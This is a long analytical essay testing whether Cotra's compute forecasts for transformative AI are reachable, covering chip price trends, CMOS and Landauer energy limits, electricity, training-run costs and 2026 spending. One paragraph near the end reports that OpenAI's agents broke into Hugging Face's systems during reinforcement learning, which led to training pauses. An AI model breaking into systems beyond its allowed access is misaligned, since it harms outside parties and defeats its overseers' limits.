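The incentives claim is hard to refute as stated, because a supporter can always say that an unsolved problem needs more time. It would look doubtful if results on some very valuable task stopped improving for a decade or more while funding and compute kept growing. Driving comes close, but there has been slow progress. A collapse in AI investment while chips were still getting cheaper would also count against the claim, whatever the technical prospects.

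### What each view predicts

These views lead to different predictions about what happens as compute grows. None of them implies that a developer will carry out a 10^38 FLOP run, so waiting to see whether anyone does would do little to settle which is right.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is the main limit (Cotra, Karnofsky) | More effective compute keeps improving every kind of ability, and missing methods turn up within years of the compute to test them | Some valuable ability hardly improves through a thousandfold increase in compute |
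| A cheaper method comes first (Yudkowsky) | A different kind of method reaches a given ability with far less compute than the trend implies | Compute requirements keep falling at a steady rate, with no change in the kind of method, into the 2040s |
| Present methods lack something (LeCun) | Language models get better at code and mathematics but stay poor at physical skills | A scaled-up language model learns to drive or to control an unfamiliar robot in a few hours |

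A fairly cheap experiment could test the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. If five years of better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 140, a language model built with 2020 methods should match a 2025 model when given 140 times the raw compute. To match a small 2025 model trained on 10^23 FLOP, the older design would need 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $4 million at Cotra's revised 2025 price. If the older design fell well short, part of the measured gain would be ability that 2020 methods cannot reach through more compute alone, and Cotra's estimates of what those methods could do with 10^38 FLOP would be much harder to believe.

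## How far the price of computation can fall

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10^24 FLOP. Prices have recently fallen faster than that. But many of the improvements behind the fall can happen only once, and even if chips were free, computation would still cost as much as the electricity needed to run them.

### The recent trend

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers AI chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the chips' combined peak speed by the amount spent on them, in constant dollars. On this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), so the price of a given speed halved every 1.7 years. Cotra's rate is equivalent to 32% a year. A tenfold improvement takes about six years at the measured rate and a little over eight at Cotra's.

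The improvement came mostly in one jump, when Nvidia brought out its Blackwell generation. Until mid-2024, while most of the money went on Nvidia's H100 at $28,000 to $30,000 each, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to Blackwell, which made up nearly 80% of the total by the end of 2025. Three years of data with a single change of generation are weak evidence for a growth rate.

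But longer comparisons give similar results. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. It therefore gives 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that performance per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, or grew 41% a year. Cotra's rate therefore looks a little slow for the past two decades.

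Epoch's measure also leaves out gains from simpler number formats. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that can do either a trillion 16-bit operations a second or two trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score both ways, even though its FLOP count doubles with the 8-bit format. Pilz and colleagues report that simpler formats raised price-performance by up to a further factor of ten.

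Part of any price is the seller's profit. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, while a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times. But Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. If the whole difference were profit, competition could cause a one-time drop in the price of Nvidia's newest chips, by a factor of about 2.5.

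### Which gains can repeat

Nvidia has published a breakdown of its own progress. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the peak speed of a single chip at running trained models rose 1,000-fold in ten years. A later set of slides on the website of the National Academies extends this to the Blackwell B200, for a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years:

| Source of the gain | Size | Can it repeat? |
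|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32-fold | Hardly, with only 4 bits left |
| Instructions that start many operations at once | 12.5-fold | Only until the overhead is gone |
| Smaller transistors | 3-fold | For some years, but each transistor no longer gets cheaper |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2-fold | Probably not by much |
| A larger area of silicon | 2-fold | Yes, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon |

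The number format matters so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows with roughly the square of their length in bits. But numbers can only get so short, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 1-bit number only two. Savings on instructions are limited too. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, but once one instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, that overhead is spread over many operations and there is little left to save. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per multiplication as a bare multiplier would need. So better design might save another factor of ten, but not a thousand.

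Smaller transistors, the original source of Moore's law, account for just a threefold gain, and they have stopped getting cheaper. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012 and that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking have "nearly stopped". *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, uses the firm's own cost model to estimate that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 in N5, an established process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and roughly $11 in the newer A16 process.

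More expensive transistors need not make chips more expensive for now. At the N5 rate, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would cost about $430, under 2% of the chip's 2025 price of $26,000. The rest pays for memory, packaging, testing, research and profit. The price could fall a lot if sellers cut these other costs and their profit, but after those cuts, the cost of silicon will again have a significant effect on the price.

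Cotra based part of her forecast on the same kind of improvement. In a passage quoted by Hadshar, she estimated that moving data accounts for 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip. She thought that keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut the total cost by a factor of three, and that using 8-bit numbers could cut it by another factor of two. Chipmakers have since moved on to 4-bit numbers.

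Cotra expected savings from larger production volumes and longer product lives. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that these savings arrive when designs stop changing, so hardware will "first get better and then get cheaper". They would partly offset a slowdown in hardware progress, but they can't lower prices much while each chip is obsolete within a few years.

The Stanford review calls specialised hardware the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt. The gains from each specialised design can run out, so steady growth depends on engineers finding new designs.

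### The least energy an operation can take

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing today. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 running at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the $30,000 the chip cost in 2023. If the chip were free, computing would cost one-eleventh as much. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

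A chip represents each bit by electric charge on its transistors and wires. To change a 1 to a 0, an ordinary circuit drains the charge, and its energy turns into heat. Engineers can save energy by using less charge. But heat makes the particles in the chip jostle at random, and if the stored energy is too small, this jostling will flip the bit.

There is also a limit that applies to any device, whatever it is made of. Suppose a circuit erases a bit by setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states have become one, and nobody can tell from the result which it was. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow the number of possible states to shrink unless the surroundings become more disordered to compensate, which means that the circuit must give off heat. Landauer's principle puts the minimum at k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room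 temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which seems to leave out the ln 2.)

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has erased the information about which pair it received.

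Ho and colleagues start from this limit and work up to a practical chip. They consider CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors, and add up its two main uses of energy.

The first is the energy needed to switch transistors. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, and the estimate assumes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. A circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. The estimate therefore uses a minimum of 30 switches per operation, and a maximum of 3,000 to allow for control circuits and other overhead. Together, these ranges give between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 operations per joule.

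The second is charging the wires between transistors:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up for each volt. It has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for more than a decade, and they assume that it could fall tenfold at most. Wires could shrink from about 240 nanometres per transistor to somewhere between 12.5 and 190. Voltage offers the largest saving because it enters as a square, and it might fall from 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. Much below that, a transistor that is off conducts nearly as well as one that is on, and the chip would need so much error correction that the saving would disappear. These inputs allow between 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper prints the upper figure as 1.3 × 10^18, but its inputs multiply to ten times that.)

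Ho and colleagues combined the two by drawing values at random from every range many times. The resulting estimates of the ceiling had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 in 16-bit operations. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Their summary of the paper gives the range as 50-fold to 1,000-fold. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023.

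The ceiling is generous because it leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips. In the paper's table of present energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from memory takes about 5, so fetching a single 16-bit number uses about as much energy as 500 operations. A chip can avoid most of this, but not all, by using each number many times before it fetches the next one.

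In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far efficiency could rise beyond the ceiling for present technology. They take that ceiling from Ho and colleagues, so their paper is not a second estimate of it. They put today's best efficiency at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which fits the B200. That chip draws about a kilowatt and can do 10^16 4-bit operations a second, not counting skipped zeros. They reason that an 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it must erase at least 8 bits. They allow for ten, and Landauer's principle then permits 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, over six orders of magnitude above today's chips. They describe their work as a rough research note.

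NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes an experimental chip that performed nearly 10^14 operations per joule while running a language model with 4-bit arithmetic. That is about ten times today's best commercial figure and a fiftieth of the central ceiling. A tenfold improvement on today's commercial chips therefore looks achievable, but reaching the ceiling depends on voltages and wire lengths that nobody has yet used in a working processor.

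### The electricity the largest runs would take

The world generates a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or roughly 10^20 joules. Dividing a run's FLOP by the operations per joule gives its energy, shown here in years of the whole world's electricity at the present rate:

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | 10^38 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700,000 years | 700 million years |
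| Best present chips, low precision | 10^13 | 100,000 years | 100 million years |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3,400 years | 3.4 million years |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 210 years | 210,000 years |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit, one standard deviation higher | 2.4 × 10^16 | 42 years | 42,000 years |
| Landauer bound for ordinary logic | 3 × 10^19 | 12 days | 33 years |

At the central 4-bit ceiling, the evolution run would use about 2 × 10^25 joules. That is about five years of the Earth's whole energy budget, using the figure of 4 × 10^24 joules a year that Erdil used to check the evolution anchor.

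The table overstates the chips' energy efficiency, because it counts only the power the chips draw and assumes they always work at full speed. The Stanford review describes a rack of 72 B200 chips that gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, or 1.7 kilowatts for each one-kilowatt chip. Cooling the building takes additional power.

It is debatable whether a 4-bit operation should count as a full FLOP. Developers still do much of their training at higher precision, although researchers have proposed ways to train networks with 4-bit numbers. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is close to existing estimates of the brain's precision, and both anchors start from the computing rate of nervous systems. I can't rule out either count. The choice changes the totals by a factor of 16, but neither run becomes affordable under either count.

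### The efficiency behind Cotra's final price

Cotra's forecast ends at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. If electricity were the only cost, the chips would need an efficiency of

10^24 FLOP ÷ (3.6 × 10^7 joules) = 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP per joule.

This is about 2,800 times the best present figure and six times the central estimate of the ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic. It is just over one standard deviation above that estimate, so given the paper's uncertainty, there is perhaps one chance in eight that CMOS chips could reach it. For 16-bit arithmetic, the price would require a figure nearly a hundred times the ceiling.

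Chips will also add to the cost. If they still cost ten times as much as the electricity they use, as the H100 did, the required efficiency would be eleven times higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. Cheaper power would lower the required efficiency. At the central ceiling, 10^24 FLOP would cost a dollar if electricity cost 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and the hardware were free.

If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, conventional chips can perform at most about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar under the central estimate of the efficiency ceiling. That is a sixth of Cotra's final figure, so her figure is at the optimistic end of what present technology allows.

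The limit is a bigger problem for the skeptics' slower path to the long-horizon run, in which chips improve by 49% a year for about another 60 years. Starting from Cotra's revised price for 2025, conventional chips can improve only about 45,000-fold, and at that rate they would reach the limit by the early 2050s.

### What other kinds of computer would have to achieve

A different technology could raise the limit, and Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude several from their estimate. One is to do arithmetic inside the memory, which would save most of the energy spent on moving data. But even if wires used no energy, switching the transistors would limit efficiency to about 2 × 10^16 operations per joule, which is the middle of the range for transistors alone and only four times the combined limit.

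To do 10^38 FLOP in a year with a tenth of the world's electricity, a computer would have to do 10^19 operations per joule. This is 2,000 times the CMOS ceiling but just within the Landauer bound, so a machine that erases bits could do it in principle. With the same energy, the evolution run would need 10^22 operations per joule, which is over 300 times the bound, so only a computer that hardly ever erases bits could do it.

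According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, the only way around the Landauer limit is reversible computing, which uses operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs and runs them on adiabatic circuits. An adiabatic circuit moves charge gradually and recovers most of its energy instead of losing it as heat. A program for such a machine can't overwrite its intermediate results, so it has to keep or undo them.

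The drawback of reversible computing is that it is slow. Less energy turns into heat when the charge moves more slowly, and as a rule a circuit that wastes a hundredth of the energy runs at about a hundredth of the speed. The developer then needs a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. As long as chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity saved. Reversible computing would therefore lower the price of a run only after chips had become extremely cheap.

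The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* adds that errors are harder to correct in reversible machines and that no real machine is perfectly reversible. Its author sees more use for them in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of, than on Earth. The author also doubts that quantum computers, which offer small speedups on a few problems of interest, will become cost-effective for general work. Davidson and colleagues leave open the possibility that reversible computing could pass the Landauer bound. Nothing in physics forbids this, but a forecast that relies on it for the evolution run assumes a two-million-fold gain over the best CMOS is likely to achieve.

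### Which estimates conventional chips could serve

The estimates with lower requirements look quite different. The table takes the central 4-bit ceiling, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and free hardware.

| Anchor | Raw FLOP | Electricity | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 0.6 terawatt-hours | $60 million |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 180 terawatt-hours | $18 billion |
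| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 1,800 terawatt-hours, or 6% of a year's world supply | $180 billion |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 210 years of world supply | $590 trillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 210,000 years of world supply | $590 quadrillion |

Conventional chips could therefore supply the raw computation for the medium-horizon estimate at a price that a very large company or a government might pay, but not for either of the two highest estimates within any budget that Cotra considered. Her spending limit for 2100 is $2.4 trillion. For that to buy 10^38 FLOP, chips would have to perform 1.2 × 10^18 operations per joule, which is more than they could reach even if every one of Ho and colleagues' inputs took its most favorable value.

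A much larger supply of energy could change the answer for the long-horizon run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. If the electricity supply grew by that much, 10^38 FLOP at the ceiling would use less than a month of the world's supply, although 10^41 would still use 70 years of it. But an economy with thousands of times as much electricity would already have changed at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, so this growth seems unlikely to be a step on the way to the first transformative AI.

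Without such a change, better algorithms have to make up the difference. At 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar, $2.4 trillion buys 4 × 10^35 FLOP. The long-horizon run would need algorithms 250 times as efficient as those of 2020, well within the 10,000-fold gain Cotra allowed. The evolution run would need a 250,000-fold gain, more than the 100,000-fold gain she allowed for it.

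## How much money, power and hardware one training run can command

Spending more on each run can't close the gap to the two largest estimates. The most expensive runs have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At today's prices, raising that to Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, now about $330 billion, would increase the compute in a run by at most about three orders of magnitude, while the gaps are more than eleven and fourteen orders of magnitude. But how soon developers can try the anchors that require less compute will depend largely on budgets.

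### What past runs cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced the training of 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023. Each was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each model, they estimated what the chips, servers and network cost to buy, then charged the run only for the value this hardware lost while the run was using it. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. That gives a simple formula, to which they added the cost of electricity:

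hardware cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $800 million new. If OpenAI started the run two years after the chips came out, and the hardware lost value at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year (0.14 × ln 10), it was by then worth about $420 million. A run of 100 days would use up about 9% of that, or $37 million. With electricity added, this is close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated.

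Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose prices they had to guess, raised the growth rate to about threefold a year. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold a year. Its estimate may differ from the 2.4-fold rate mainly because it covers different models and years, since Cottier and colleagues' data stop in 2023.

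Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring the cost of the largest run to about $1 billion by the end of 2026, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would bring it to more than $4 billion. Published estimates are lower than both, so either growth has slowed or outsiders can't estimate the cost of the most expensive recent runs. If growth continued at these rates, a run would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP by about 2033 at the slower rate or 2030 at the faster one. Cotra expected spending to reach that level in about 2042.

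These figures exclude staff and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of that cost, and energy made up 2% to 6%.

### Budgets in 2026

Most of the money for AI hardware comes from a few very large companies. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of more than $640 billion for the year, and by spring they had raised that to about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of their October plans at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

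Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51 billion went to its cloud business. But other companies buy AI hardware too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP.

The four companies can't pay for many more increases of this size out of their own earnings. According to Fitzgerald, their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13% in one day after its profits disappointed investors, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The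 companies still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion.

The AI companies that train the best-known models have smaller budgets. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months, more than half of it in the third quarter. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Still, OpenAI's expected computing bill for the whole year is about 0.15% of US GDP, less than a sixth of Cotra's ceiling for a single run.

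### How little of the total reaches one run

A trillion dollars of investment is spread across many companies and uses, so it doesn't mean that anyone can spend that much on one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together, counting the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest was used to run smaller companies' models or to select the posts and advertisements people see on social media.

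An AI company then has to divide its share of compute between training and other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that, in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Most of that research money doesn't pay for final training runs either. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu draw on share-sale documents from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Developers also run trial experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run, so the newer evidence fits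 the upper part of their range.

If OpenAI divided its compute as Anthropic does and used as much as half of its research compute for final runs, it would spend about $17 billion on all its final runs in 2026. That is a twentieth of Cotra's ceiling for a single run. OpenAI could put more into one run by delaying experiments and turning customers away. A nine-month run using 80% of its compute would cost about $30 billion.

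A developer with more compute may still choose a smaller run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI apparently expected to gain more by training a smaller model further with reinforcement learning than by doing another very large run on text. Total spending can therefore keep rising while the largest run stays the same size or shrinks.

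For a few years, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total, so fourfold growth would require the whole industry's investment to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If that investment started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of world output. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

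### Whether a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It concluded that such runs would probably be feasible if a developer was willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Of the four constraints it studied (power, chips, data, and communication delays between chips), it expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

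| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (raw FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US data centers | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |

Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts once servers and cooling were included, so the run drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per joule by 2030, simpler number formats to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

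To estimate the power supply, Epoch assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 gigawatts. This is slightly more than the run needs, but a single site was unlikely to supply that much, so the developer would probably have to train the model across several sites connected by very fast links.

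Power supply has so far grown faster than Epoch assumed. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later. According to Epoch AI, the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If those forecasters are right, the two companies will together have over a third of the 30 gigawatts four years early, though some of it may be outside the United States.

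Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the site could perform about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, a fifth of the 2030 target.

The whole target would take the equivalent of about 17 million H100s running for nine months, which looks achievable by 2030. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If this sales growth lasts through 2026, and spending then stays flat while a dollar still buys 49% more computing power each year, chipmakers will have sold the equivalent of about 280 million H100s by the end of 2029. The run would need 6% of them, a smaller share than OpenAI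 had of working compute in 2025.

Chip supply has still been tight. In 2024, Epoch AI expected chip output to depend mainly on fast memory and on advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Its *Data Insights* names the same two bottlenecks for 2025. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late.

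The training runs themselves are harder to judge, because the largest published estimate is still 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If nobody has trained anything larger by the end of 2026, compute will have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That rate is within the recent range, but it leaves no room for a slowdown.

The run would cost far less than Cotra's ceiling. Seventeen million H100 equivalents would make a slightly larger system than the one Nesov priced at $140 billion for 2028. By Cottier and colleagues' method, a nine-month run uses up about a quarter of the value of new hardware, so this one would cost roughly $40 billion, or 0.1% of US GDP. Given the 140-fold gain in algorithms estimated for 2020 to 2025, the run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^31 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is above Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31, but the long-horizon estimate is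 more than three million times larger.

### Why growth may slow before then

Developers may not build as fast as the supply of power and chips allows. Epoch AI expects delays because larger investments depend on things that take longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to arrange | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
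| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Re-equip a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch also expects investors to proceed in steps. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see how well the resulting products sell before deciding on the next one. The longer each step takes to build, the longer they wait for those sales results.

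The extra year that Epoch adds for each tenfold increase doesn't seem enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster by five years, from 2030 to 2035. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch made the estimate, so a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps away. At an extra year per step, the delay would be about two years, or just under three if the second step takes two years longer. Five years is roughly the full waiting time for a project of that size, but the recent growth rate already includes the waits for the data centers that companies are building now. (Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch gives the delay per step as eight months, which would shorten it further.)

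The 2026 budgets showed no sign of this slowdown. Epoch had started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, and that growth rate has since risen to threefold. Companies have also committed money well before seeing the returns on earlier investments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. However, Anthropic can cancel some of these commitments. Tom's Hardware lists a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2, that Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice starting in early 2027.

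Anthropic doesn't need all the cash for its chips in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments used to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, will cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But the guarantee shifts risk to Broadcom, and a supplier can guarantee only so much debt before lenders start to doubt that it could pay.

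Developers could also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may have a better model by the same date.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a developer wants to finish by a certain date and can't change its chips or methods once the run has started. A run of T years gets T years of work out of the chips, but it has to start T years early, when chips and methods were worse by a factor of e^(gT). Here g is their combined rate of improvement. The result is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold:

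g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so T = 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

Because both rates are uncertain, the limit could be from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the present trend, runs will reach it in about May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. They could partly avoid the limit by adding new chips during a run.

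Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile, but the extra time would make little difference to the largest estimates. At the rates Cotra assumed for the long-horizon anchor, the best length is about 19 months. To perform 10^38 raw operations in nine months, a developer would need about 8 × 10^15 H100 equivalents, 400 million times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Doubling the length of the run would only halve that number.

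Developers sometimes delay training runs that they have the compute for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the end of that month. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. These pauses were short, and OpenAI may have used the chips for other work. But if larger runs produce more dangerous models, a company or its government may decide against a run it can afford.

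### What could justify a run costing 1% of GDP

A company that spent $330 billion on one run would need revenue of $250 billion a year to recover the cost, ignoring interest. This assumes that it sells the resulting model for two years and keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, marketing and paying partners, the share that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic kept in early 2026. If experiments cost as much as the run itself, the company would need $500 billion a year.

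A training run at Cotra's ceiling would cost roughly five times the combined annual revenue of the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI (2026) puts that revenue at $105 billion a year as of August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If OpenAI meets that forecast and keeps growing, a run at Cotra's ceiling could be a reasonable investment some time in the 2030s.

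However, total revenue overstates the return on such a run, because a company that already has a good model would earn much of that revenue without the new one. The run has to pay for itself out of the additional revenue. Competitors may also catch up within two years and force prices down. OpenAI already forecasts spending $856 billion on compute from 2026 to 2030, more than the $840 billion it expects in revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions just to recover what it has committed to spend, and that its revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter than in the second.

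The upfront cost of the hardware would be even larger. A nine-month run that uses up $330 billion of its hardware's value needs about $1.4 trillion worth of new hardware, more than the world now spends on AI chips and data centers in a year. Finishing the same training in 100 days would take $3.7 trillion worth.

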